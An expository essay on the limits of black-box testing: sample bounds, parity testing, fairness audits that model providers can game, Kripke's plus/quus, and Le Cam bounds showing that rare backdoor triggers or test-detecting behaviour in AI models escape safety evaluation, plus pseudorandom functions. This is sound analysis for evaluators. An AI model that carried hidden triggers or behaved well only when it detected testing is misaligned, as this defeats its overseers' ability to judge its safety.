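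To guarantee the output to within ε everywhere, the observer therefore needs a sample within ε/L of every point. Each sample covers a cube with sides of length 2ε/L, so covering the whole space takes at least (L/2ε)^d samples. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 10 samples for one input, 1,000 for three and 10²⁰ for twenty. Choosing each query after seeing the previous answers does not help here, because every answer is 0 and so gives no information about where to sample next.

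A stronger assumption can remove this drawback. Engineers often know the equations of a machine but not all of the constants in them. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (Musavi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum of unknown mass and length. It proves that random inputs are enough to find the unknown constants if the known parts of the equations are smooth enough and some conditions on noise and stability hold. It also constructs examples where those parts are smooth enough to be differentiated any number of times, but random inputs may not be enough.

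### No disagreements in m comparisons

Random sampling can also avoid the dependence on the number of inputs, if the observer accepts a bound on how often two functions disagree instead of a bound on the output at each input. Suppose the observer draws m inputs independently from a distribution D and compares the hidden function with a reference function on each. If the two functions disagree with probability p on an input drawn from D, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)^m.

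This chance falls below 5 per cent when p is larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/m), which is approximately 3/m because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After m comparisons without a disagreement, the observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 3/m. This bound is 1 per cent for 300 comparisons and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. An observer who always follows this rule will state a false bound at most 5 per cent of the time.

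The bound requires a reference function chosen before the comparisons, but not a slope limit or a small hypothesis class. With only one candidate, the formula for approximate learning gives 461 samples for a 1 per cent error at 99 per cent confidence, compared with 1,847 for the 20-bit parities. The larger number accounts for the risk that any of about a million wrong candidates fits the sample by chance. An observer who picks a candidate because it fits some data therefore needs fresh data to use the smaller number.

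A very low bound on the disagreement rate requires many comparisons. A bound of one in a million requires about three million without a disagreement. If one disagreement turns up in m comparisons, the bound rises from about 3/m to about 4.7/m.

The bound holds only for the distribution D. In the earlier example, a parity function's output flips whenever the first ten of its 20 input bits are all ones. A sample of a thousand uniformly random inputs will include no such input about 38 per cent of the time, and the observer will then correctly state that the function disagrees with ordinary parity on at most 0.3 per cent of uniformly random inputs. This bound does not apply to a distribution made up only of inputs that start with ten ones, on which the two functions always disagree.

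### Testing whether a function is a parity

An observer may want to know whether the hidden function belongs to a certain class without needing to know which member it is. *Property testing* answers a slightly easier version of this question. A property tester should accept every function in the class and, with high probability, reject every function that is far from the class, but it may give either answer for functions in between.

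Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a test of this kind for parities in 1990. It uses the earlier rule that adding two inputs of a parity adds their outputs. The observer picks two inputs x and y uniformly at random and queries f(x), f(y) and f(x + y). The test rejects if f(x) + f(y) does not equal f(x + y) modulo 2.

A parity never fails this test, so if the outputs are reliable, a single failure proves that the hidden function is not a parity. A pass is weaker evidence because other functions often pass by chance, and its strength depends on how often they fail. Mihir Bellare and colleagues proved in the 1990s that any function differing from every parity on at least a fraction d of inputs fails each round with probability at least d.

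The proof compares f with every parity. For each parity, let a be the share of inputs on which f agrees with it minus the share on which f disagrees. If f differs from that parity on a share d of inputs, then a = 1 − 2d. Fourier analysis shows that, over all parities, the squares of the values of a add up to 1, and that the probability of passing a round is one half plus half the sum of their cubes. Let A be the largest a. Each cube is at most A times the corresponding square, so the cubes add up to at most A. The probability of passing is therefore at most (1 + A)/2, which equals 1 − d, where d is the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest parity.

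If f is more than 1 per cent away from every parity, it passes one round with probability below 0.99 and 299 independent rounds with probability below 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5 per cent. At three queries a round, 897 queries are enough to reject any such function with 95 per cent probability. A more detailed analysis reduces the total to about 300 queries. An altered output can show up in any of a round's three queries, so a function close to a parity fails almost three times as often as the simple bound suggests.

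The 20 queries that identify a 20-bit parity work only if the function is a parity, which is what this test checks. The number of queries the test needs doesn't depend on the number of bits. Identifying a parity on a million bits takes a million queries, but 897 are still enough for the test.

An observer who sees 299 passes can say with 95 per cent confidence that the function is within 1 per cent of some parity, but not which one. The observer cannot say that the function is exactly a parity, because a 20-bit parity with one flipped output would pass all 299 rounds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed the test to go with a method for correcting the occasional wrong output of a function that is close to a parity.

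### Measuring a model's fairness

Fairness audits apply the same idea to AI models that make decisions about people. An auditor may want to know whether a lender's model approves men more often than women, without wanting or being allowed to reconstruct the model. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies this problem for *demographic parity*, which requires a model to approve the same share of each group. The auditor estimates the gap between the two shares.

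The simplest method is to draw random people from each group, query the model on them and compare the approval rates. About 770 people from each group are enough to estimate the gap to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many people. The sample sizes are the same for a simple cut-off on income and for a neural network with billions of weights, because the auditor estimates only two averages and learns almost nothing else about the model.

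*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes queries that reveal less. With two groups, the auditor submits one person from each, and the model's owner returns only the difference between the two decisions: 1 if the model approves only the first person, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average of these answers over random pairs equals the gap in approval rates. How the auditor pairs people up doesn't matter, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two groups' averages.

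If every answer is 0, the auditor knows that there is no gap. But the model may approve everyone or refuse everyone, and both functions remain in the consistent set no matter how many of these queries the auditor makes.

The owner is only partly protected. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, since it can arise in only one way. Ajarra and Basu measure the leak by how much the set of consistent candidates shrinks. If an audit reduces 1,000 candidate models to 20, it has leaked log₂(1000/20), or about 5.6 bits. They also prove that finding a small set of comparisons that would identify every candidate is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. This makes it hard to plan a reconstruction that uses the fewest queries, but someone who can make more queries than the minimum doesn't need to solve that problem.

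The method starts with a class of possible comparison functions and queries only pairs on which the remaining candidates disagree. In tests on three public datasets, including criminal records and credit applications, it generally had a much smaller error after 1,000 queries than two simpler methods, one that estimated the gap directly and one that reconstructed the model first. Reconstruction had almost no error when it found the true model in a finite list of candidates, but outside such tests an auditor may not have a list that contains the true model.

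Owners may also give false answers, so Ajarra and Basu have the auditor ask about many similar pairs and take the most common answer. When an owner could falsify answers with a probability of 40 per cent, the average error on one task rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. The method assumes that similar pairs usually get the same honest answer, and that the owner falsifies each answer with a probability below one half.

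### Models that change after the audit

An accurate audit can go out of date as soon as it ends. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. Yan and Zhang consider a company that deliberately changes its model after an audit. They assume only that the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could repeat them, and that it must come from the same hypothesis class.

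A random sample does not protect against this. Suppose one group has 2,000 people, the model can assign any combination of decisions to them, and the auditor queries a random 1,000. If the model approves 600, the auditor estimates an approval rate of 60 per cent, which is probably close to the truth. But the company can then refuse or approve all of the other 1,000 people, so the rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. This is Manski's calculation with half the population missing. The original estimate relied on the unqueried people being similar to the queried ones, and a company that knows who was in the sample can make them different.

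Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every model in the consistent set has a gap close to the auditor's estimate. An auditor can achieve this by narrowing the sharp bound on the gap until its width is at most twice the permitted error, then reporting the midpoint. The auditor does not need to identify the model, because many different models may have almost the same gap.

The number of queries this takes depends on the hypothesis class. If the lender uses a cut-off on a single score with a million possible values, twenty queries are enough to find it, as with the threshold functions earlier. The lender then can't change any decision without contradicting an earlier answer or abandoning the cut-off rule. For any finite class, Yan and Zhang describe a strategy that needs as few queries as possible in the worst case, but choosing each query is computationally intractable. They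 therefore also give a more practical randomised method that needs nearly as few queries.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that clever strategies stop helping when the model is flexible enough. If the hypothesis class contains every possible assignment of decisions, the width of the sharp bound on the gap is

2 − (share of the first group queried + share of the second group queried).

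The approval rate in each group can vary by as much as the unqueried share of that group. The gap is the difference between the two rates, so the width of its range is the sum of the two unqueried shares. If an auditor queries 10 per cent of each group, the width is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If the model approved 60 per cent of the queried people in both groups, each group's rate could later be anywhere from 6 to 96 per cent, and the gap could be as large as 90 percentage points in either direction.

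This formula depends only on how many people are queried in each group, not on which people are chosen or how they answer, so no strategy can beat random sampling that queries the right number from each group. How the queries are divided can make a large difference. In a population of 1,000 with groups of 300 and 700, 300 queries leave a width of 1.4 if the auditor divides them proportionally, and 1.0 if they all go to the smaller group.

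The result is about protection against later changes to the model. If the auditor only wants to measure the gap in the current model, 770 random people from each group are still enough, however flexible the model is. Godinot and colleagues also note that an auditor who doesn't know the hypothesis class is in the same position as one whose class contains every function. They extend the argument to models that can fit any answers in the audit while following a chosen pattern almost everywhere else, but prove only a lower limit on the width for these models.

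Experiments on three datasets of students, criminal defendants and adult incomes covered about 500 configurations of four types of model, including linear models and decision trees. With 10 per cent of each dataset queried, more flexible models generally left more room for manipulation, and the width came close to 2 for the most flexible ones on the student and income data. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations were usually not very flexible and left almost no room for manipulation, so a company that simply chose the most accurate model would be easy to audit.

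To evade the audit, a company could choose a more flexible configuration. In most cases, switching from the most accurate configuration to the most manipulable one reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than input-output access, or should require companies to supply fairness certificates that an auditor can check.

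## Why a limited number of queries cannot separate some functions

An auditor who tests a very flexible model learns little about the people left out of the test, regardless of strategy. A more general argument covers every possible method, and needs only two functions that produce the same evidence but differ in what the observer wants to know.

### Plus and quus

The best-known pair of this kind comes from philosophy. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The obvious answer is 125. A sceptic objects that all the person's past sums also fit a different function, which Kripke calls "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

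x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the person has been computing quus all along, the answer is 5. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56.

One query with a larger number would separate the two functions, but the sceptic can then propose a new rival. Hossein Khani, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, describes "skaddition", which matches addition for all numbers small enough for the person to add in a lifetime and returns 5 for the rest. No sum the person could do would distinguish it from addition.

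Kripke's sceptic allows a person perfect knowledge of their own past behaviour and thoughts, and still asks which fact makes "plus" mean addition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). An observer with a box has a milder problem, which is a gap in the evidence. The box would return a particular output for every input, whether or not anyone tries it, so there is a fact about which function it computes, but the observer can't discover that fact from the sums seen so far.

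### Three premises

The argument against the observer has three premises:

1. Both functions belong to the hypothesis class.
2. Both give the observer the same evidence, at least with high probability.
3. They differ in the quantity the observer wants to know.

Any method, however clever, must give the same answer in both cases if it receives the same evidence in both, so it is wrong in at least one. An observer who has seen only smaller sums could hedge on 68 + 57 by answering 65, which is off by 60 whether the box computes plus or quus. Any other answer is off by more than 60 for one of the two functions.

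### Le Cam's two-point bound

Two functions usually produce similar but not identical evidence. The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed a method for this case. Its basic idea, according to *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026), is to find two values that are far apart but lead to almost the same distribution of observations.

Suppose the quantity we want differs by Δ between two functions, and a fair coin decides which function is in the box. An observer estimates the quantity from input-output samples. We then guess that the box holds the function whose true value is closer to the estimate. If the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least Δ/2.

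Let V be the total variation distance between the two distributions of evidence. The best possible guess is wrong with probability (1 − V)/2, which is one half if the distributions are identical and zero if they don't overlap. The average error of the estimate is therefore at least Δ/2 × (1 − V)/2, or

(Δ/4)(1 − V).

The average error over the coin toss can't exceed the larger of the two expected errors, so every method has an expected error at least as large as that average on one of the functions.

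For the two models that answer "yes" 50 and 51 per cent of the time, V is about 0.08 after 100 answers, so even the best guess about which model is answering is wrong 46 per cent of the time.

V can be hard to calculate for many samples, so proofs often replace it with something simpler. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) uses the fact that if the distance for one sample is V, then 1 minus the distance for m samples is at least (1 − V)^m. For 100 answers from the two models, this gives a lower bound of 0.37, while the true value is 0.92. *Minimax Rates for Estimating Powered Sliced Wasserstein Functionals* (2026) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of difference, and applying that approach here gives a lower bound of 0.90.

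The divergence works well when an alteration shifts many answers slightly. When an alteration completely changes the answers on a few inputs, the divergence is useless, because it is infinite if one function gives outputs that the other never gives. In that case, (1 − V)^m is exact.

### Triggers that are rare in testing

Srivastava applies Le Cam's method to the safety testing of AI models. Each output receives a loss between 0 and 1 based on how harmful it is. A safe model has the same average loss on trigger inputs as on other inputs, while an unsafe model's average loss differs between them by L. An evaluator wants to estimate the average loss in deployment from m random test inputs. At most a share ε of inputs are triggers in testing, while at least a share δ are triggers in deployment.

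The safe and unsafe models' average losses in deployment differ by at least δL. One test input gives different evidence for the two models with probability at most ε, so for m inputs 1 − V is at least (1 − ε)^m. By Le Cam's bound, any estimate has an expected error on one of the models of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and the safe model has no loss, the unsafe model does harm in half of its uses but on only one test input in a thousand. After 100 tests, the limit is 0.125 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11.

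| Test inputs | Chance of no triggers | Srivastava's lower limit on the error | Smallest achievable worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 0.124 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.113 | 0.226 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 0.006 | 0.012 |

The last column is for an evaluator who knows both candidate models. If a test input is a trigger, the output shows which model is being tested. If none is, the evaluator's best estimate is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 in either case. The smallest worst-case error is therefore 0.25 times the chance that no test input is a trigger. Srivastava's limit is half that because his proof turns the estimate into a yes-or-no guess.

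Srivastava also calculates how many random tests it takes to find a trigger. With ε = 0.001, the average is 1,000, and the paper states that a 95 per cent chance of finding one "requires" 2,996. The exact minimum is 2,995. The proof shows only that 2,996 tests are enough, because it replaces 0.999^m, the chance that m tests all miss, with the slightly larger e^(−0.001m). The difference is trivial here, but with ε = 0.5 the formula gives six tests when five are enough.

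These figures are for a known ε, but an evaluator who has not found a trigger doesn't know how rare triggers are. After 3,000 tests without one, triggers could still make up to 0.1 per cent of test inputs under the 3/m bound. If they make up 0.001 per cent, 3,000 tests will miss them 97 per cent of the time. For any number of tests, a sufficiently rare trigger keeps the lower limit close to δL/4, just as skaddition still fits the sums that rule out quus.

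### When the observer chooses the queries

If two known functions always give different outputs on some input, an observer who can choose inputs can separate them with a single query. For example, querying 68 + 57 separates plus from quus. An argument that covers chosen queries therefore needs a large group of rival functions, so that no single query rules out many of them. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) includes a version of Le Cam's inequality that compares two groups of hypotheses instead of two individual ones. When researchers choose how to run an experiment, as in *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026), the bound must also hold for every design they could choose.

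Computer scientists often prove such limits with an *adversary argument*. Suppose an adversary holds a function from the earlier class of 20-bit functions that return 1 on a single input or always return 0, but answers 0 to every query without first deciding which function it is. After 10,000 different queries, the adversary can still choose the constant function or a function that returns 1 on any one of the other 1,038,576 inputs, because all of these functions match the answers given. An observer following a fixed procedure would ask the same queries and reach the same conclusion for each of them, so it would be wrong for at least one.

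If the observer picks queries at random, no single function has a 1 that the queries are sure to miss. Andrew Yao's minimax principle makes it possible to prove a limit by picking the function at random instead. If the 1 is equally likely to be at any input, 10,000 queries find it less than 1 per cent of the time, however the observer chooses them.

Srivastava's theorem for adaptive evaluators uses this principle with many triggers instead of one. Each input gets a random number between 0 and 1 and is a trigger if that number is below ε. A random polynomial of degree m − 1, calculated in a finite number system, can supply these numbers. Knowing its values at m − 1 inputs gives no information about its value at another, just as a cubic through three given points can take any value at a fourth. Each new query therefore has probability ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were.

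The chance that m queries hit any trigger is at most mε. If none of them does, the safe and unsafe models give identical answers. Srivastava concludes that every adaptive evaluator has a worst-case expected error of at least

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers as before, this is 0.000225, about 500 times smaller than the limit for random tests. The adaptive limit depends on ε and not on δ because the triggers are scattered at random, so each input has a chance ε of being a trigger, whether it comes from a user or the evaluator. The average share of triggers in deployment is therefore ε, no matter which inputs are common there.

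Triggers can be rare for the evaluator and common in deployment only if whoever supplies the deployment inputs has some information about where the triggers are. For example, an evaluator who tries 10,000 codes on the six-digit combination lock from earlier has a 1 per cent chance of opening it, but an owner who knows the code can open it every time. If a model does harm whenever it receives such a code, and all its users send the code, Le Cam's bound for the evaluator rises to almost L/4. Srivastava describes the separation as computational and proves it with cryptography, but a shared secret is enough when the evaluator's queries are limited.

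The adaptive theorem also requires that the evaluator be unable to query the inputs that make up most of deployment, a condition Srivastava does not state. If all users send one particular input and the evaluator happens to query it, the evaluator learns the average loss in deployment, so the error is zero and the formula is wrong. Less extremely, 50 stock questions might account for 60 per cent of a chatbot's use. If an evaluator tries all 50 and finds no trigger, only the other 40 per cent of use could still contain one.

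### Is the hypothesis class too rich?

Le Cam's argument does not apply to an observer who can justifiably exclude one of the two functions. For 20-bit parities, it gives almost no lower limit on error after 20 random samples, because any two parities disagree on half of all inputs and V is within a millionth of 1. Similarly, if any trigger must be one of 50,000 words and work in any prompt, 50,000 queries are enough to find it or show that none exists.

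Practical defences against backdoors rely on restrictions like these. Srivastava lists some that look for clusters in a model's internal activations, and others that assume triggers respond in a particular way to small changes in the input. He argues that these defences would miss randomly scattered triggers, which have no such regularity. His argument is based on his construction, and he has not tested the defences on a trained network.

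An evaluator may have good reasons to think that nobody built such a strange trigger into a model, for example because independent inspectors supervised its training. But those reasons have to come from outside the test results, which would be the same with or without the trigger.

### Is the evidence really the same?

Srivastava's proofs assume that the safe and unsafe models behave identically outside the trigger set, but real alterations may cause small differences there. As the earlier figures show, detecting a change from 50 to 51 per cent in the probability of "yes" on an ordinary question takes far fewer queries than finding a one-in-a-million trigger at random. But the evaluator must know the original probability, since 51 per cent is not suspicious in itself.

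The proofs also assume that safe and unsafe outputs on trigger inputs never overlap. Overlap would make the evaluator's job harder. If the two output distributions on a trigger are only 0.1 apart in total variation, hitting a trigger once will usually not show which model gave the answer. Srivastava extends the bounds to this case, but the adaptive extension contains an error. It multiplies the bound by 1 − c, where c is the distance between the two distributions. With no overlap, c is 1 and the bound is zero, which contradicts his earlier positive bound for the same case. The factor should be removed, because the models give the same answers whenever no query hits a trigger.

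### Does the difference matter?

Whether the difference between the two functions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, triggers with ε = 0.001 change the average loss by at most 0.001, so an evaluator who wants an answer to within 1 per cent can ignore them. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model ever does harm, the same triggers change the answer from no to yes.

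The number of uses also matters. If only 0.001 of inputs are triggers and a model does harm on each one, it would do harm about a million times in a billion replies.

### Does a preference for simple functions help?

Kripke argues that we can't answer his sceptic by saying that plus is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a set of course notes, explains his reasoning with the example of electrons. Scientists can't observe electrons directly, so they choose among theories partly by simplicity. A being that could see electrons wouldn't need to. Simplicity can help to choose between claims about what the facts are, but the sceptic claims that no fact makes "plus" mean addition, and simplicity can't create one.

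Kripke's reply does not apply to the box, since the box computes a particular function. An observer can reasonably guess that it computes the simpler candidate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* notes that many standard methods, including curve-fitting, take simplicity into account, though justifying this remains a difficult problem.

Assuming that simpler functions are more likely lowers the average error but not the worst-case error. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a 1 per cent chance of having the trigger from the earlier example, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.5. After 100 tests with no sign of the trigger, that chance falls only to 0.91 per cent, so nearly all of the evaluator's confidence comes from the initial estimate. If the evaluator reports that the model does no harm, the expected error is less than 0.005 averaged over both possibilities,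 but 0.45 if the model does have the trigger.

A preference for simplicity strongly favours a clean function over any one variant with a single flipped output, but favours it much less over all such variants together. Describing a 20-bit parity takes 20 bits, one for each position. Describing a parity with one flipped output takes another 20 bits to locate the flip and perhaps 10 more to say that there is an exception. If each extra bit halves a function's prior probability, each variant is about a billion times less likely than the clean parity. But the flip could be at any of 1,048,576 inputs, so the variants together are only 1,024 times less likely than the clean parity, and each query rules out just one of them.

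How much an exception lengthens a description also depends on the language used. In a language where quus is a basic operation, plus needs the extra clause. The simplicity of the clean function is also weak evidence against a deliberately added backdoor, because whoever adds one is not trying to keep the function simple.

### Are worst cases relevant to trained models?

The bounds apply to a class of models built to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Documented backdoors show that language models can contain triggers. This supports including such models in the hypothesis class, but it doesn't show how many ordinary models have triggers.

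How much weight to give the worst case depends on how the model was produced. If someone may have designed it to pass the tests, the evaluator should expect something close to the worst case that the designer could build. If nobody did, a trigger could still arise because the tests omit conditions that are common in deployment. An evaluator who thinks of those conditions can test them, as in Srivastava's example of the car that has hardly been driven in snow. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing is harder to deal with because its trigger is any sign of real use. Testers then need inputs that the model can't distinguish from real ones.

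### Srivastava's white-box theorem

Srivastava argues that access to a model's internals avoids these limits. The theorem assumes a *probe*, a procedure that examines the model's parameters and an input to predict whether the input activates a trigger. The probe's *sensitivity* is the share of trigger-activating inputs it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other inputs it leaves unflagged. Its quality, γ, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

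The evaluator can correct the share of flagged inputs for the probe's mistakes by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by γ. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, γ is 0.8. If the probe then flags 42 per cent of deployment inputs, the true share of triggers is about (0.42 − 0.10)/0.8, or 40 per cent.

According to the theorem, the evaluator can estimate the average loss in deployment to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, from

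18 ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

deployment inputs and the same number of test inputs. For the probe above, with r and η both at 0.05, this is about 62,000 of each.

The comparison with black-box testing is unfair because only the white-box evaluator receives deployment inputs. An evaluator who had those inputs and could score the model's outputs on them would not need a probe, since averaging the losses on 738 random deployment inputs would estimate the average loss with the same accuracy and the same risk of failure. The theorem therefore shows the value of deployment inputs but doesn't establish any advantage from seeing the internals.

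The theorem's proof is also faulty. It uses a formula meant to correct the estimated losses for inputs the probe has misclassified, but the correction works only in special cases. Suppose triggers make up 10 per cent of inputs, with a loss of 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, so the average loss is 0.1. With the same probe, the formula puts the loss on triggers at about 0.56 instead of 1, and the final estimate of the average loss is about 0.01. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error.

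A probe that works on test inputs alone would be more useful, but triggers would still be rare among those inputs. With ε = 0.001, the 90 per cent accurate probe flags about 101 of every 1,000 test inputs, only about one of which is a trigger. The evaluator also has to know the probe's sensitivity, which is hard to measure without known triggers.

If real deployment inputs are unavailable, an evaluator can use a substitute distribution. Srivastava shows that when the substitute is a total variation distance τ from the real distribution, using it adds at most τL to the estimate's error, for both the simple average and the probe. But if half of the real inputs are of a kind absent from the substitute, τ is at least 0.5, and with L = 1 the extra error can be as large as the 0.5 gap between the safe and unsafe models.

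## Functions that no efficient observer can tell apart

In the examples so far, the observers who failed lacked evidence. An evaluator who never hits a trigger has nothing to analyse, however fast their computer is. But an observer can also fail when the evidence fits only one function, because finding that function would take too long.

*Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, begins with an early example from Alan Turing. In 1950 he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. The program used only 1,000 units of storage, so a long enough list of replies would have ruled out nearly every other program of that size, but finding the one that remained was difficult.

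### A key of 128 bits

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali made this idea precise in *How to Construct Random Functions* (1983). A *pseudorandom function* F_s comes from a family of functions, and its owner selects it by picking a random string of bits s, the *key*, which is kept secret. Anyone with the key can compute F_s(x) quickly for any input x. An observer who lacks the key and can only query the function cannot feasibly tell it from one whose outputs all came from coin tosses, even if they choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

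Suppose the key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible keys, and each query returns one bit. If the outputs under different keys behave like independent coin tosses, each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 observations, one wrong key remains on average. The chance that any wrong key remains is about one in a million after 148 observations and about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ after 256, so by then almost certainly only one function is consistent with the samples.

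The observer still doesn't know which function that is. Checking one key against the data is easy, but a computer that checked a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A parity on 128 bits has the same number of candidates and needs about the same amount of data, but an observer can solve the observations as linear equations in about two million elementary steps. A good pseudorandom function has no structure that allows a similar shortcut.

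Accepting a small error doesn't help either. By the earlier formula for approximate learning, 9,333 random samples contain enough information to learn a function from any class of 2¹²⁸ functions with 99 per cent accuracy and 99 per cent confidence. But the formula assumes that the observer can find a function that fits the samples.

The encryption standard AES is a practical example. With a 128-bit key, it turns each 128-bit input into a 128-bit output, so two queries return 256 bits and almost certainly determine the key. Bogdanov and Rosen report that years of scrutiny have revealed no significant weakness in AES. Its predecessor, DES, has a key of only 56 bits, so the computer above could try every key in 20 hours. DES also has some exploitable structure, and Mitsuru Matsui found an attack that uses 2⁴³ queries, or about nine trillion, instead of trying every key.

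### Computational indistinguishability

An observer examines a box and then accepts or rejects it. The observer's *advantage* in telling two kinds of box apart is the difference between its probabilities of accepting each kind. The two kinds are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient observer has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" usually means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any such power.

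Without the time limit, the largest possible advantage is the total variation distance V from the previous section. For 256 output bits, a random function can produce any of 2²⁵⁶ strings, while the 128-bit keys can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them. V is therefore at least 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸, and Le Cam's lower bound on the observer's error is close to zero. An observer with unlimited time could conclude that the function is keyed whenever some key fits the data and would almost never be wrong, but an efficient observer does hardly better than guessing.

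A preference for simple functions doesn't close this gap, because an observer has to find the simple function before preferring it. Describing the pseudorandom function F_s takes only 128 bits for the key plus a short program that is the same for every key, whereas listing the outputs of a random function on 128-bit inputs takes 2¹²⁸ bits.

### How to build one

Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build a pseudorandom function from a simpler program, a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient observer can tell from a truly random string. Their method uses a generator that doubles the length, for instance from 128 bits to 256.

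To calculate F_s for the input 010, the owner runs the generator on the key and keeps the left half of the result, because the first bit is 0. The owner then runs the generator on that half and keeps the right half of the new result, because the second bit is 1. The third bit is 0, so the owner runs the generator once more, and the left half of that result is the output. Each input corresponds to a path down a binary tree. For 128-bit inputs the tree has 2¹²⁸ endpoints, but reaching any one takes only 128 runs.

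The proof works down the tree one level at a time. If the strings at one level were truly random, the strings at the next would be outputs of the generator on random inputs, which an efficient observer can't tell from random. Each level and each query adds a little to the observer's possible advantage. If no efficient observer can distinguish the generator's output from random with an advantage above 10⁻²⁰, a million queries on 128-bit inputs give an advantage of at most about 10⁻¹².

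### Why prediction would break the function

The definition only requires that the function look random, but this also makes it impossible to learn efficiently. Suppose that someone claims to have an efficient learner that can predict outputs of F_s on new inputs. A tester receives a box that contains either F_s, with a random key, or a truly random function, and can use the learner to find out which:

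1. The tester runs the learner and answers each of its queries by querying the box.
2. The tester picks a new input at random and asks the learner to predict the output.
3. The tester queries the box on that input and accepts if the prediction was right.

If the box contains F_s, the tester accepts as often as the learner predicts correctly, say 51 per cent of the time. If the box contains a random function, the earlier outputs give no information about the new one, so the prediction is right half the time unless the learner has already queried the new input. After a million queries on 128-bit inputs, the chance of such a repeat is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

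The tester's advantage is therefore almost exactly 0.01. About 27,000 repetitions with new inputs would separate the two cases with a 5 per cent risk of error, as with the two models that answer "yes" 50 and 51 per cent of the time. But by definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so the learner can't exist.

Because the key is random, the argument also rules out learners that work only for some keys. A learner that predicted perfectly for one key in a thousand and guessed for the others would be right 50.05 per cent of the time on average, which is still more often than the argument allows.

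A *Boolean circuit* is a network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, and any efficient program can be turned into a fairly small circuit for inputs of a given length. So if pseudorandom functions exist, small circuits can compute them, and no efficient method can learn every function that small circuits compute, even approximately and with chosen queries. Each answer from a pseudorandom function halves the number of possible keys, unlike in the combination lock, where nearly every query returned the same answer, but an efficient observer still can't predict the next answer.

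### Formulas, automata and noisy parities

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) credits Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant with the first hardness results that hold whatever form the learner's prediction rule takes. Their results cover Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that the result for formulas follows from the assumption that finding discrete cube roots is hard.

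The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55, so 7 is a cube root of 13 modulo 55. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can calculate such roots quickly. When 55 is replaced by a product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows an efficient way to find the roots without the factors.

If a box holds the secret factors and returns one binary digit of the cube root of its input, random samples from it don't help an observer, who can make equally good ones by picking a root and cubing it. An efficient learner that could predict each digit from such samples could therefore find cube roots without the box. This argument fails when the learner chooses the queries, because the observer can't work out the root of a number that the learner picked. Pseudorandom functions are hard to predict even with chosen queries. Bogdanov and Rosen list some that can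 be computed by circuits with a fixed number of layers, and also by small formulas.

Kearns and Valiant also proved that finite automata, a form of the finite-state machines discussed earlier, are hard to learn from random samples. But for automata, this difficulty disappears if the learner can choose its queries, because Angluin's method then learns them efficiently, at least approximately.

Choosing queries also helps an observer learn a parity with errors. Suppose a parity on 1,000 bits has the wrong output on 10 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. Servedio reports that researchers commonly believe no efficient method can learn such parities from random samples. An observer who chooses queries can test whether the parity depends on a bit by flipping that bit in a random input and seeing whether the output changes. Each comparison gives the wrong answer 18 per cent of the time, when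 exactly one of the two outputs is wrong. Taking the majority over 51 comparisons reduces the risk of error to less than one in a million for each bit, so about 100,000 queries recover the whole parity with 99.9 per cent confidence.

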